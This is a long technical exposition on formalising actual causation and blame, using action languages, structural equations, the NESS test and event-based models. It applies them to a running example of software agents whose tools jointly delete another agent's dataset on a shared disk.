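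Sometimes two actions have a joint effect that neither has alone. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a table with a glass of water on it. Two people can lift the table from both ends at once without spilling, but lifting one end and then the other would spill the water. They suggest treating each combination of actions as an action in its own right. If a combination is impossible, Gelfond and Inclezan's language can express this with the statement "impossible *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ if *p*". For agents that share a disk, it is usually better to break each tool's run into single file operations and put those in order. Gelfond and Lifschitz assume that all elementary actions take equally long, which is plausible for two deletions but hardly for two whole programs.

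Some events happen without an agent causing them. For example, the scratch folder might empty itself whenever it is full. In B, the emptying can be treated as an ordinary action and listed in the trajectory. The model then includes the effects of the emptying, but not the fact that the full folder triggered it. C+ can express this with a law whose effect is an action, such as "caused sweep if full". *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* describes such laws but does not use them. The difference could matter a great deal to C, because if tidy filled the folder and so triggered the emptying, then without C's run the index would not have moved and the folder would not have emptied itself.

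An action is nondeterministic if it has more than one possible successor in the same state. Static laws alone can produce this, as *Answer Set Planning* points out. Suppose one of two cached files must be deleted when a disk is over its quota, and the modeller writes "file 1 is gone if the disk is over quota and file 2 is not gone", plus the same law with the files swapped. Writing a large file then has two possible results. C and C+ can express nondeterminism directly, as in "tidy may cause scratch if present". Balduccini and LeBlanc add an effect that makes a fluent's value *unknown*, so a reasoner can keep treating it as unknown instead of splitting every later step into cases.

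Whether tidy is nondeterministic depends on who describes it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues make this point about turning off a computer. A layman finds that it sometimes fails, while an expert knows the conditions under which it fails. The maker of tidy might know that it moves every small file that no program has opened for a month, while C would have to write "may cause". We should use the maker's law to work out what actually happened to the index. C's law is relevant to what C could have foreseen.

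### B or C+

C+ extends C, a language that Giunchiglia and Lifschitz published in 1998, and it rests on the causal logic of Giunchiglia (2004), in *Nonmonotonic causal theories*. Its fluents can have more than two values, so the index needs only one, *location*, with the values *home*, *scratch* and *gone*:

```
inertial location
tidy causes location = scratch if location ≠ gone
sweep causes location = gone if location = scratch
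caused usable iff location ≠ gone
```

The static law that a missing index is not in the scratch folder is no longer needed, because *location* can have only one value at a time. But the modeller now has to write inertia as a law. "Inertial location" abbreviates one law for each value. For example, if the index was at home before the action and is at home after it, that is a sufficient cause for its being at home.

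C+ distinguishes between what is true and what has a cause. A transition is possible only if the laws that apply to it provide a cause for every fact in the new state and for nothing that is false there. After A's sweep, the sweep law provides a cause for *location* = *gone*. The inertia law for *scratch* doesn't apply, because the index is no longer there. "Iff" abbreviates two laws, one making the dataset usable unless the index is gone and one making it unusable by default, so ¬*usable* also has a cause. A state with the index gone and the dataset still usable is impossible, because nothing would cause *usable* to be true.

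The two languages give the same results for the shared disk. Gelfond and Lifschitz proved that a description in B can be translated into C by rewriting the laws and adding inertia for every fluent, provided that the static laws contain no loops. If there is a loop, the two languages can give different results. Suppose there are two copies of the dataset, and the software marks each copy as invalid whenever the other is invalid. In B, if both copies are valid, they stay valid until an action changes one of them. In the C translation, both can become invalid at the same instant without any action, because each copy's invalidity is then a sufficient cause of the other's. That would be a serious defect in a model meant for assigning blame. A modeller can avoid it by replacing the loop with a single law that the copies are either both valid or both invalid.

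Such loops are one reason to prefer B, and recursion is a related one. In *Action Language BC*, Lee, Lifschitz and Yang call recursive definitions B's main advantage and mention that a decision support system for the Space Shuttle used them. "A file is unusable if it depends on an unusable file" is a recursive law, and shared systems have many such dependencies.

C+ is useful because many things change without anyone acting on them. Lee and colleagues describe a leaking container whose level drops by 3 units at each step, from 10 to 7 to 4 to 1, unless somebody refills it. This is awkward to express in B, where every fluent has inertia. In C+, the modeller can replace the inertia law with a different default. The same approach suits disks, where locks expire and free space shrinks as logs grow. C+ also handles triggered events and has extensions for norms.

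For an accident with files that stay where they are until somebody moves them, B is better because it needs fewer laws and the result can be checked by hand. When resources change by themselves or events set off other events, C+ is worth the extra work. Modellers who want features of both languages can use BC+, which Babb and Lee (2025), in *Action Language BC+*, designed to include recursive definitions as well as optional inertia and laws about actions. The program that Babb and Lee (2026) describe in *CPLUS2ASP* can run descriptions in B and in most practical forms of C+.

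### What counts as damage

The table shows that *usable* went from true to false. To call this damage, one needs to know whose dataset it is and that its owner would rather have it working. So for each fluent that describes somebody's property, add an owner and an order of its values from worse to better. *Usable* belongs to B, and false is worse than true. Then:

An owner suffers damage in state *s′*, compared with state *r*, if some fluent that belongs to the owner has a worse value in *s′* than in *r*.

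It is cleaner to list only *usable* among the fluents B owns. Tidy's run then does no damage by itself, and the damage occurs at the sweep. If B also owned *scratch*, with false as the better value, tidy would have damaged B's property as soon as it moved the index. That result isn't absurd, since people do object when others move their things, but it mixes the loss of something valuable with the violation of a right, and a norm against moving other agents' files already covers the violation.

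The definition does not specify which state to compare the result with. Comparing it with the state before the action requires only the trajectory, but gives wrong answers when the property is already changing. Sweep took the disk from *s*₁, where the dataset was usable, to *s*₂, where it was not, so this comparison counts it as damage. But suppose somebody half-mends Lee and colleagues' leaking container, so that it loses 1 unit in the next step instead of 3 and goes from 10 to 9. By this comparison, the helper has damaged it, although without the repair it would have held 7. The comparison can also miss damage. Suppose B's index is already broken, a job is about to rebuild it, and A kills the job. The dataset is unusable before and after, so A counts as having done nothing to B.

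The alternative is to compare with the state that would otherwise have come about, which Gelfond and Lifschitz's query language R can express. A query in R can refer to any moment of the actual trajectory and test what would necessarily be true if certain actions had followed from there. In their example, someone toggles both suitcase latches at once and the suitcase stays closed, and the laws imply that it would have opened if they had toggled only the first latch. For the disk, "necessarily usable after waiting, at the time of the sweep" is true, because waiting changes nothing and the dataset still works in *s*₁. Both comparisons give the same result here.

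This one handles the leak and the interrupted repair correctly, but somebody has to choose the alternative to what A did. A might have waited, asked B first, or emptied the folder an hour later, and emptying it later would still have ruined the dataset. Also, if some effects are nondeterministic, there may be no single state that would have resulted. Gelfond and Lifschitz question what it could mean to assume that a coin would have come up heads if Jack had tossed it.

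A worse problem arises if another agent was going to empty the scratch folder a minute after A did. The dataset would have been unusable a minute later anyway, so by this comparison A's sweep did no lasting damage. The other agent found the folder already empty, so it did none either. B's dataset is ruined, but under this definition B has no grounds for complaint. The definition was only supposed to establish what B lost, but "worse than it would have been without A's action" is already a claim about what A's action caused.

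A workable compromise is to compare the outcome with the state that the laws produce when no agent acts. Files don't change by themselves, so for the disk this is the same as the state before anyone acted, and B's loss counts as damage even if other agents were about to empty the folder. For the container it is the level after an ordinary leak, so the helper who left 9 units did no damage. A repair job that is already running can be included in the description as a triggered event, and then killing it also counts as damage. It is harder to say whether a job that an agent had only promised to run should count too. That probably depends on whether B was entitled to the repair, which can't be determined from a description of the disk.

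### How a wrong law misleads

Suppose the modeller forgets that the dataset depends on the index and omits the law "¬usable if ¬present". The sweep still causes ¬*present* directly, and ¬*scratch* still follows. But *usable* was true before the sweep and no law now makes it false, so it persists. The description contains no contradiction to reveal the omission, and an investigator who relied on it would conclude that B had no grounds for complaint. Inertia makes this mistake easy because a fact whose dependence is left out stays as it was unless another law changes it.

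A missing condition can shift the blame instead. If the modeller writes "sweep causes ¬present" without "if scratch", sweep deletes the index in the model wherever it is, even in B's own folder. Running sweep in *s*₀ then leads directly to *s*₂, so it makes no difference whether C ran tidy first. C appears harmless, while A, who did what the disk's custom allowed, appears to have run a tool that destroys other agents' files wherever they are.

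Without "if present", tidy's law would have the effect *scratch* even when the index was missing. No state has a missing index in the scratch folder, and no law could bring the index back, so tidy would have no successor state. The model would therefore imply that nobody can run tidy on a disk without B's index, and a single log entry showing that someone did would expose the error.

Somebody has to check the dataset itself to discover a missing static law. B's complaint is such a check, and investigators should enter it into the model as an observation. In Gelfond and Lifschitz's query language Q, which deals with past events, investigators list their observations as axioms and ask what follows. If the axioms include "usable does not hold at the end" and the laws imply that it does, no trajectory fits all the axioms. A statement follows in Q if it is true in every trajectory that fits the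 axioms, so when none fits, every statement follows, including both "C ran tidy" and "C did not run tidy". Investigators should therefore check that at least one trajectory fits before they believe any answer.

Writing the laws is tedious, so people might want a language model to do it. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, tried this on 30 puzzles. A language model wrote a description in BC+, a reasoning program ran it, and the model used the output to revise the description. The revisions raised the number of descriptions that ran without syntax errors from 7 to 26, but only 15 of the 26 gave correct answers. The experiments date from 2024, and newer models would presumably do better. But errors would be harder to find in a description of an accident on a shared disk, because there is no known solution to check it against, as there is for a puzzle.

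## Testing for cause by changing what was done

We can calculate the result of the but-for test by removing an action from the trajectory and applying the laws of the shared disk to what remains. If C had not run tidy, A's sweep would have deleted only rubbish. If A had not run the sweep, the index would have stayed unharmed in the scratch folder. The loss depended on both actions, so C and A both caused it.

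The test treats C and A alike because causal laws don't include rights, so it gives B two culprits instead of one. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) trace the idea behind the test to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as an object followed by another where, "if the first object had not been, the second ...".

### A second sweep an hour later

The but-for test has the same problem as the definition of damage when a second agent is about to empty the folder. Suppose A runs sweep at three o'clock and deletes the index, and a fourth agent, D, runs sweep at four and finds the folder empty. Without A's sweep, D would have deleted the index, so A's sweep fails the test. D's sweep fails too, since the index was already gone. Only C's action still passes, although C never deleted anything.

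Philosophers call this preemption. In Ned Hall's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, yet almost everyone agrees that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

B could satisfy the test by complaining only about the hour between three and four, when the dataset was unusable but would have been working without A's sweep. That is enough if B lost an hour's business. But if B's complaint is that the dataset no longer works at all, A can still deny causing the loss by arguing that somebody else would have caused it later.

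### Variables and equations

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. The geneticist Sewall Wright seems to have been the first to use such equations for causal relationships, in the 1920s, and Judea Pearl developed the version used in most of this literature. Six true-or-false variables are enough to model the disk with two sweeps. *Tidy* means C runs tidy, and *sweepA* and *sweepD* mean A and D run sweep. *ByA* means A's sweep deletes the index, *byD* means D's sweep deletes it, and *loss* means the dataset is unusable in the evening.

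```
byA  = tidy and sweepA
byD  = tidy and sweepD and not byA
loss = byA or byD
```

These equations follow from the laws of the disk. A sweep deletes the index only if the index is in the scratch folder, which requires tidy, and D can't delete a file that A has already deleted. Whether the three agents run their tools depends on factors outside the model, such as what their operators asked for. Variables that stand for these factors are exogenous. All other variables are endogenous, and only they can be causes.

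The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. To find out what would have happened if A had not run sweep, we intervene by setting *sweepA* to false and then work down the list. We can also intervene on a variable that has an equation, by replacing the equation with a fixed value. For instance, setting *byD* to false means that D's sweep does not delete the index, whatever else happens.

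Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that it is not circular to define cause with equations that already describe causal influence, because the equations express the effects of interventions, not what caused what on a particular occasion. For example, the three equations above also hold on a day when nobody runs sweep and nothing goes wrong.

### The modified definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and made it simpler. Let *X* be one or more variables with the actual values *x*, and let φ be the outcome. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

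1. *X* = *x* and φ are both true in the actual situation.
2. There are other values *x′* for *X*, and a set *W* of variables (possibly empty), such that φ becomes false when one sets *X* to *x′* and holds every variable in *W* at the value it actually had.
3. *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*]¬φ, where *M* is the model, *u* the outside circumstances and *w* the actual values of *W*. The square brackets contain the interventions. If *W* is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so any single action that passes that test is also a cause under this definition. The third condition removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

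*W* may only be held at its actual values. So when we ask about A's sweep, we may hold *byD* at false, because D's sweep deleted nothing, but we may not suppose that D stayed away at four, because D did sweep then.

| Change | Held at its actual value | byA | byD | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | true | false | true |
| A does not sweep | nothing | false | true | true |
| A does not sweep | byD | false | false | **false** |
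| D does not sweep | anything | true | false | true |
| C does not run tidy | nothing | false | false | **false** |

The third row shows that A's sweep is a cause. C's run of tidy is a cause as well, by the plain but-for test.

D's sweep is not a cause. If D doesn't sweep, *byA* is still true and the dataset is still lost, whichever variables we hold fixed. D's sweep isn't part of a larger cause either. Any combination that includes it would also have to change *tidy*, *sweepA* or *byA* to prevent the loss. Each of these is a cause by itself, so the minimality condition removes D's sweep.

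In the third row, D sweeps a folder that contains the index, yet the index survives, which should be impossible. A glitch could spare this one file, but the justification doesn't depend on how likely a glitch is. Halpern's reason for the restriction is that when people argue that Suzy broke the bottle, they point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Holding *byD* at false keeps D's sweep as harmless as it really was and lets us test whether the loss depended on A. Readers who distrust such impossible scenarios may prefer to stay with the actual trajectory, as lawyers do with the NESS test (whether an action was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm). Halpern says that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

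### Why the definition changed twice

The two earlier versions allow the modeller to give *W* values that it did not actually have. In the preemption case, we can imagine that D never swept. The loss then depends on A's sweep, and A is a cause. But we could also imagine that A never swept and conclude that D is a cause, so these versions need a further condition to exclude D. Roughly, the action must still be enough for the outcome under the imagined changes, even if some variables on the way from the action to the outcome return to their actual values. D fails this condition because if A had not swept but *byD* had kept its actual value of false, D's sweep would not have led to a loss.

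The 2001 version of this condition was too weak. Suppose C runs tidy, nobody runs sweep, and a disk fault destroys the index. The loss occurs if C runs tidy and A runs sweep, or if there is a fault. If A had run sweep and there had been no fault, the loss would have depended on tidy, so the 2001 definition counts C's run of tidy as a cause, even though the fault did all the damage. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found an example with this structure, in which one man loads a gun for another, who never fires it, and the prisoner dies from a third man's shot.

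The 2005 version requires the action to be enough to produce the damage even if only some of the imagined changes take place. If we imagine away the fault but leave A not sweeping, the dataset survives C's run of tidy, so C is not a cause. The modified definition rules C out in one step, because the fault destroys the index even without tidy, and we may not imagine the fault away.

### Two sweeps at once

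Now let A and D run sweep at the same moment. On a real file system, usually one of two simultaneous deletions succeeds and the other returns an error, which makes this preemption with a very short interval. To get a true tie, assume that the disk collects requests for a second and then empties the folder once if it has received any. One equation describes the result:

```
loss = tidy and (sweepA or sweepD)
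```

This is a case of overdetermination, so neither sweep passes the but-for test: the other would have been enough. There is also no variable like *byD* to hold at false. Changing both sweeps saves the dataset, but changing either alone does not. Under the modified definition, the pair "A ran sweep and D ran sweep" is therefore a cause, and each sweep is only part of it. If ten agents had swept in that second, all ten sweeps together would be the cause. C's run of tidy is still a cause by itself.

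Under the 2005 definition, each sweep is a cause. If D had not swept, the loss would have depended on whether A did, so A's sweep qualifies, and D's qualifies in the same way. Halpern proved more generally that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. He also thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense.

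He sees merit in both answers, and the modified one seems more informative for assigning blame. Either C or A could have saved the dataset alone in the original dispute, but neither A nor D could have in the tie. The 2005 definition gives "cause" in all four cases, while the modified definition distinguishes the dispute from the tie. Readers could wrongly take "only part of a cause" as an acquittal. If A and D could both escape blame because the other's sweep was enough, nobody would answer for the deletion. Measures of degree of responsibility address how large a share of the blame each should bear.

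### Leaving out the deletion variables

Without *byA* and *byD*, the case in which D swept an hour after A has the same equation as the tie: the dataset is lost if C ran tidy and at least one of A or D swept. The verdicts are therefore the same too. Under the modified definition, D's sweep of an empty folder is as much a part of the cause as the sweep that deleted the file. Under the 2005 definition, D's sweep is a cause in its own right.

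Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can identify the real cause in a case of preemption only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the cause. They compare this with evidence in court, where a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left to argue that one gunman killed the victim rather than the other. On the disk, the evidence might be a log entry that records which process deleted the index, or the fact that B's queries began to fail at three o'clock.

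If no such evidence survives, investigators should say they don't know which agent deleted the index. They should not drop the variables and report that both agents were part of the cause, because that would treat the two sweeps as having played the same role when one of them did nothing.

### Does the modeller decide the verdict?

The original dispute had two causes partly because the model included two actions. B could have locked the index. If we add a variable for whether B did, B's failure to lock it also passes the but-for test, as does the maker's decision to let tidy move files of that kind. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a car crash that an engineer might attribute to the design of the road, an educator to the driver's poor training, a sociologist to the pub nearby and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. All four answers are reasonable. But an investigator who wants to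 blame a particular party can exploit this freedom to choose variables by leaving out everyone else's actions, or by making them exogenous, since exogenous variables can't be causes.

A worse example comes from adapting one of Halpern's own. Take the tie between A and D, and add a variable *onlyD*, which is true if D sweeps and A does not:

```
onlyD = sweepD and not sweepA
loss  = tidy and (sweepA or onlyD)
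```

The loss is the same as before for every combination of actions. But *onlyD* is false in what actually happened, so we may hold it false. If A does not sweep and *onlyD* stays false, the dataset survives, so A's sweep is a cause. D's sweep is neither a cause nor part of one. A and D did the same thing in the same second, yet an advocate for D has cleared D by adding a line to the model. An advocate for A could add *onlyA* instead, which would clear A and make D's sweep a cause.

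Halpern regards this as a strength. In his version, which has lightning and a dropped match instead of the sweeps, including such a variable shows that we care whether the fire was due to the lightning. If the model has separate variables for "only the lightning", "only the match" and "both", then the lightning and the match are each full causes. This fairly describes what people do when they want an explanation, but it is a poor defence when the purpose is to assign blame, because D's advocate cares only about clearing D.

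The general replies to the objection are better. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check them by intervening. A model in which sweep deletes files outside the scratch folder is wrong, and running sweep on a test disk would show it. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* replies that the definition rightly moves the argument to the question of which description of the events is better. People who disagree about a cause usually disagree about that, and legal disputes already work this way.

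Halpern and Hitchcock also explain that a choice of variables is bad if the values of different variables are logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't both be variables, since nobody could make the second true and the first false. By this rule, *byA* needs rewording, because A's sweep cannot delete the index if A doesn't sweep. Changing it to "The index disappears at three o'clock" avoids the problem without changing the derivation.

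A variable also needs enough values to express the alternatives that matter. If C could have told tidy to skip small files, a variable that records only whether C ran tidy omits C's best alternative. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that an added variable changes a verdict only if it opens a new path of influence. *OnlyD* does this by giving A's sweep a second path to the loss, so variables like it deserve the closest scrutiny.

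Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, argues that extra variables often record a real difference between two stories that share an equation. For example, a lamp with three switches, each with three positions, might light when at least two switches match. If two match and the third does not, the third seems irrelevant. A second lamp might light when at least one position has no switch in it. Its equation is the same, but the third switch now matters because it helps leave a position empty. Adding variables for the mechanism distinguishes the two lamps.

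Two stories can have the same form but differ in what people expect. Suppose that B, fearing a sweep, moves the index back to its own folder, but A had already decided not to sweep. Either A's decision or B's move would have been enough to save the dataset, so the case has the same form as the tie. Under the modified definition, the two together are the cause of the dataset's survival, although people don't usually look for a cause when a dataset keeps working. Halpern and Hitchcock handle such cases by ranking situations by how normal they are.

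A verdict about cause may still change each time someone adds detail to the model. In his paper on stability, Halpern considers only conservative additions, which leave all relations among the old variables unchanged. He proves that under the 2005 definition, a series of these additions can make an event alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one. The construction starts with two unrelated events. It adds a condition that in fact held, and makes the second event depend on the first if the condition fails. Under the 2005 definition, the modeller may suppose that the condition failed, so the first event becomes a cause of the second. Adding another variable stops it from being a cause, adding a further one makes it a cause again, and so on.

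Halpern calls the theorem disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice, since unnoticed features are rarely relevant except in freak circumstances. He also proved that no conservative addition can turn a single action from a non-cause into a cause if scenarios in which a new variable departs from its own equation are too abnormal to count.

Neither result carries over directly to the modified definition. The construction fails because the modified definition doesn't allow us to suppose that a condition failed when it held. But the protection causes a problem in the preemption case. To show that A was a cause there, we held the new variable *byD* at false while D swept a folder with the index in it, which departs from the variable's equation. If such scenarios don't count, A's sweep is again part of a cause together with D's, and the definition no longer handles preemption.

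So the objection is partly right, because the modified definition still lets the modeller choose some verdicts, though not all. For assigning blame, two extra rules would help. The model should include a variable about how the loss came about only if some record or test could show its value. If it includes a variable for one agent's route to the loss, it should include a matching variable for every other agent in the same position. *ByA* and *byD* satisfy both rules, while *onlyD* without *onlyA* breaks the second. Halpern's own standard is looser, since he accepts variables that correspond to nothing physical as long as the modeller is prepared to intervene on them.

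### Causes and the power to prevent

Structural equations treat an agent's action like any other variable and don't show what the agent was able to do. Logics of agency often use a concurrent game structure instead, in which each agent chooses a move in every state and the moves together determine the next state. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two by building a game structure from a causal model. The modeller marks some variables as agents' choices and assigns the rest to the environment. Agents whose variables come earlier in the chain of equations move first, and the equations determine the environment's values. Each final state matches the result of intervening in the causal model to set the agents' variables to the moves they made.

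Their example is a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals the obstacle, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal and the braking are each but-for causes of the safe outcome. Likewise, in the game, the detector can withhold its signal, which leads to a collision if the others react according to the equations, because the assistant doesn't brake without a signal.

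The disk example with A, C and D becomes a one-round game because no agent's choice depends on another's in the equations. The game has eight final states, one for each combination of running and not running the tools.

*Causes and Strategies* shows that what a group of agents did is a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy for avoiding the outcome when everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Bulling and Dastani's condition for group responsibility is stricter, because the group must be able to prevent the outcome whatever everyone else does. To apply the but-for condition, investigators can ask an agent's operator whether the agent could have prevented the outcome, given what the others were going to do.

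In the preemption case, A could not have saved the dataset, because D was going to sweep at four. To show that A was a cause, one must first fix *byD* at false and then build the game from the altered model, in which A can save the dataset by not sweeping. Kerkhove and colleagues prove a general version of this for the modified definition. As they acknowledge, one has to know beforehand which variables to hold fixed, so the game cannot be used to discover a preempting cause. Each game also covers only one set of outside circumstances, and the causal model has to be deterministic and free of loops.

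The theorems also need two small repairs. In the original dispute, A and C together had a strategy for saving the dataset, since both could have done nothing. Read literally, the first result then implies that the pair of actions is a but-for cause. But each action is a cause on its own, so the pair is not minimal. The result needs the added condition that no smaller group had such a strategy.

The other repair is to a version of the theorem for cases in which all the variables held fixed are agents' choices. This version groups those agents with the agents whose actions are the suspected cause. In the tie, A and D could have saved the dataset by both refraining, so the theorem as stated would make A's sweep a cause by itself with D's sweep held fixed. But if D's sweep is held fixed, the index is lost whatever A does. The proof assumes that the agents whose choices are held fixed repeat their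 actual moves, and the theorem should include that assumption.

These tests assume that the other agents keep following the same equations, but real agents adapt to each other. If A had stopped emptying the scratch folder, D might have started to empty it every half hour. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds payoffs to causal models, along with decisions that have no fixed rule until the agents choose one. Investigators can then check, for example, whether an intervention would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. To use such a model on the shared disk, investigators would need to know what D was trying to achieve as well as what D did.

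## Tracing the damage back through the laws

When D swept an hour after A, we could show that A was a cause only by imagining that D emptied a folder containing the index but left the index behind. An investigator who dislikes such scenarios can stay with what actually happened, using the record for the order of the actions and the laws of the disk for their effects. The investigator can then find the step at which the dataset stopped working, identify the action that had this effect, and trace back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

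Comparing the first state with the last is not enough to determine what an agent caused. Camilo Sarmiento and colleagues explain why in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, using the trolley problem, in which an agent can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Suppose a hitman shoots one of these people before the trolley arrives. A program that attributes every change between the two states to the agent at the lever will attribute the shooting to that agent.

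### The step at which the dataset broke

LeBlanc (2018), in *Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning About Actions and Change*, uses AL, a language related to B that has the same equation for successor states. She calls an event a transition event for an outcome if the outcome is false in the state before the event and true in the state after it. In the shared disk example, A's sweep is the only transition event for "the dataset is unusable".

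She also uses the equation to tell whether the event brought about the outcome directly or indirectly. A's sweep did so indirectly, through the static law about the dataset.

LeBlanc then looks for earlier events that "set the stage". A transition supporting event is the most recent event that made true a condition the transition event needed. The law for sweep has the condition *scratch*. C made this condition true by running tidy, so tidy supported the transition. In LeBlanc's own example, Suzy loads a gun and shoots a turkey. The shot kills the turkey, but if the gun was empty at first, an explanation that leaves out the loading is incomplete.

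An outcome can also have several parts. Suppose B complains of losing both the dataset and some photographs, and D had deleted the photographs the day before A's sweep. The sweep completes the outcome, and D's deletion is an outcome supporting event because it caused the loss of the photographs.

These labels don't measure fault, since C's run of tidy only "supported" the loss, yet C is the agent that broke a norm.

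### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in 1985, in response to the failures of the but-for test. Under the NESS test, a condition was a cause of a consequence if it belonged to a set of earlier conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the consequence, but would not have been sufficient without it.

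On the disk, C's run of tidy and A's later sweep form such a set, given that the index existed. If we take away either one, the rest is not enough, so both are causes. D's sweep at four o'clock is not a cause, because its set would have to include "the index is in the folder at four", which was false. A's sweep is still a cause even though D would have deleted the index if A had stayed away, because a cause has to be necessary only for its own set to be sufficient.

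Critics of the test say that logic captures "sufficient" badly. Suppose B's software writes an error message only when the index is missing. The message is then logically sufficient for the index to be missing, but it did not delete the index. Wright replies that he means causal sufficiency, which requires a set to contain every condition on the "if" side of a causal law. One-way laws like those of B already express this notion.

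Wright's test is the second of three stages. A court first looks for wrongful conduct, then asks whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and finally asks whether other causes should reduce or cancel the defendant's liability. He holds that only the second stage is purely factual. Sarmiento and colleagues adopt this division, and they object to Halpern and Pearl's definitions partly because choosing what to hold fixed looks to them like a policy decision.

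### Automatic events and other people's choices

The Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, describes how events make fluents true or false. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) added automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold, whereas an action also needs an agent to choose it. In earlier programs for the trolley problem, the programmer had written into the rules whether each killing was intentional. The three wanted a program to work out an action's consequences from a morally neutral description of the world instead.

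Described in this way, the disk has two actions and two automatic events:

```
tidy    makes scratch true
sweep   makes emptying true
delete  occurs when emptying and scratch; makes present and scratch false
break   occurs when present is false; makes usable false
```

*Emptying* means that the folder is being emptied, and it lasts one step. The event *break* replaces the static law about the dataset, so the dataset now fails one step after the index disappears.

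Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia define causes on this basis in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018). An event causes the fluents it makes true, a fluent causes an automatic event if the fluent is one of the event's preconditions, and these links can form a chain. Tidy caused *scratch*, which caused the deletion, which caused the break. Sweep caused the break in the same way, through *emptying*.

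If a chain leads to somebody's choice, the relation is "enables" instead. When John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Berreby and colleagues argue that we can be fully responsible for the automatic events we set off, but not fully causally responsible for what others choose to do.

Whether C caused the loss depends on when A can run sweep. In this model, A can run it at any time, so *scratch* is a condition of the deletion and C caused the loss. If A could run sweep only when the folder had something in it, *scratch* would be a condition of A's action, and C would only have enabled A to act, even though the same file would have been lost in the same way.

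The rules also don't require a precondition to stay true between the action that made it true and the action that relied on it. Suppose C runs tidy on Monday, B puts the index back on Tuesday, agent E moves it into the scratch folder again on Wednesday, and A sweeps on Thursday. C's run made *scratch* true, and *scratch* was a precondition of the deletion. Read literally, the rules therefore make C's run a cause of Thursday's loss, even though B had undone it.

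### The NESS test in an action language

Sarmiento and colleagues close this gap in their formal version of the NESS test. Their language, like that of Berreby and colleagues, has actions and automatic events, and it allows several events to occur at once. An event's actual effects are only the changes it made, so running a tool has no actual effects if the result it would produce is already in place.

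To find the direct causes of a condition that is true at time *t*:

1. Choose a set *W* of literals that are all true at *t* and together make the condition true, with none to spare. The paper calls this set the backing.
2. Divide *W* according to when its literals became true. For each of those times, find a set of events that made the literals true, again with none to spare.
3. Check that each literal stayed true from then until *t*.
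4. The direct causes are these events and no others.

The direct cause of a single literal is the last event that made it true. In the story where the index is put back on Tuesday, that event is E's move on Wednesday, so C is cleared.

The direct cause of a loss is often an automatic event, which nobody can blame. So the definition is applied again, to the conditions that triggered that event:

| What needs explaining | Backing | Events that made it true |
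|---|---|---|
| The dataset is unusable | ¬*usable* | break |
| Break occurred | ¬*present* | delete |
| Delete occurred | *emptying*, *scratch* | sweep, tidy |

The two conditions in the last row became true at different times, *scratch* when C ran tidy and *emptying* later, when A ran sweep. The trace stops at these two events because both are actions. Sarmiento and colleagues call this result a set of decisional causes. When two agents sweep at once, each sweep is a cause by itself under their account, whereas under Halpern's modified definition each is only part of a cause. D's late sweep is not a cause because it triggered no deletion.

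Stopping the trace at actions makes sense if C chose to run tidy. If C's operator had scheduled the run and C only carried it out, the modeller could treat tidy as an automatic event, and the trace would continue to the operator. The definition doesn't specify which description fits an AI agent, so the modeller has to decide that beforehand, and the decision determines who appears in the last row.

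The language has no static laws, so every indirect effect needs an automatic event like *break*. It also has no conditional effects, so the model separates A's sweep from the deletion. Both limits are easy to work around here, but on a large system the modeller would have to write an automatic event for every dependency and accept short intervals in which an index is gone but its dataset still counts as usable.

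### Achievement causes in the situation calculus

The situation calculus describes a changing world in ordinary logic. It has axioms for what is true at the start, an axiom for when each action is possible, and one successor state axiom per fluent, which gives the exact conditions for the fluent to be true after any action. Two of these axioms for the disk are:

```
scratch after a  iff  (a = tidy and present) or (scratch and a is not sweep)
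usable after a   iff  usable and not (a = sweep and scratch)
```

Each axiom covers both change and inertia. The static law about the dataset is now part of the second axiom, which has to list sweep and any other tool that can delete the index. LeBlanc cites the treatment of indirect effects as one reason to prefer AL.

In the calculus, an operation called regression turns a question about the state after an action into a question about the state before it. For example, "Is the dataset unusable after sweep?" becomes "Is it already unusable, or is the index in the scratch folder?"

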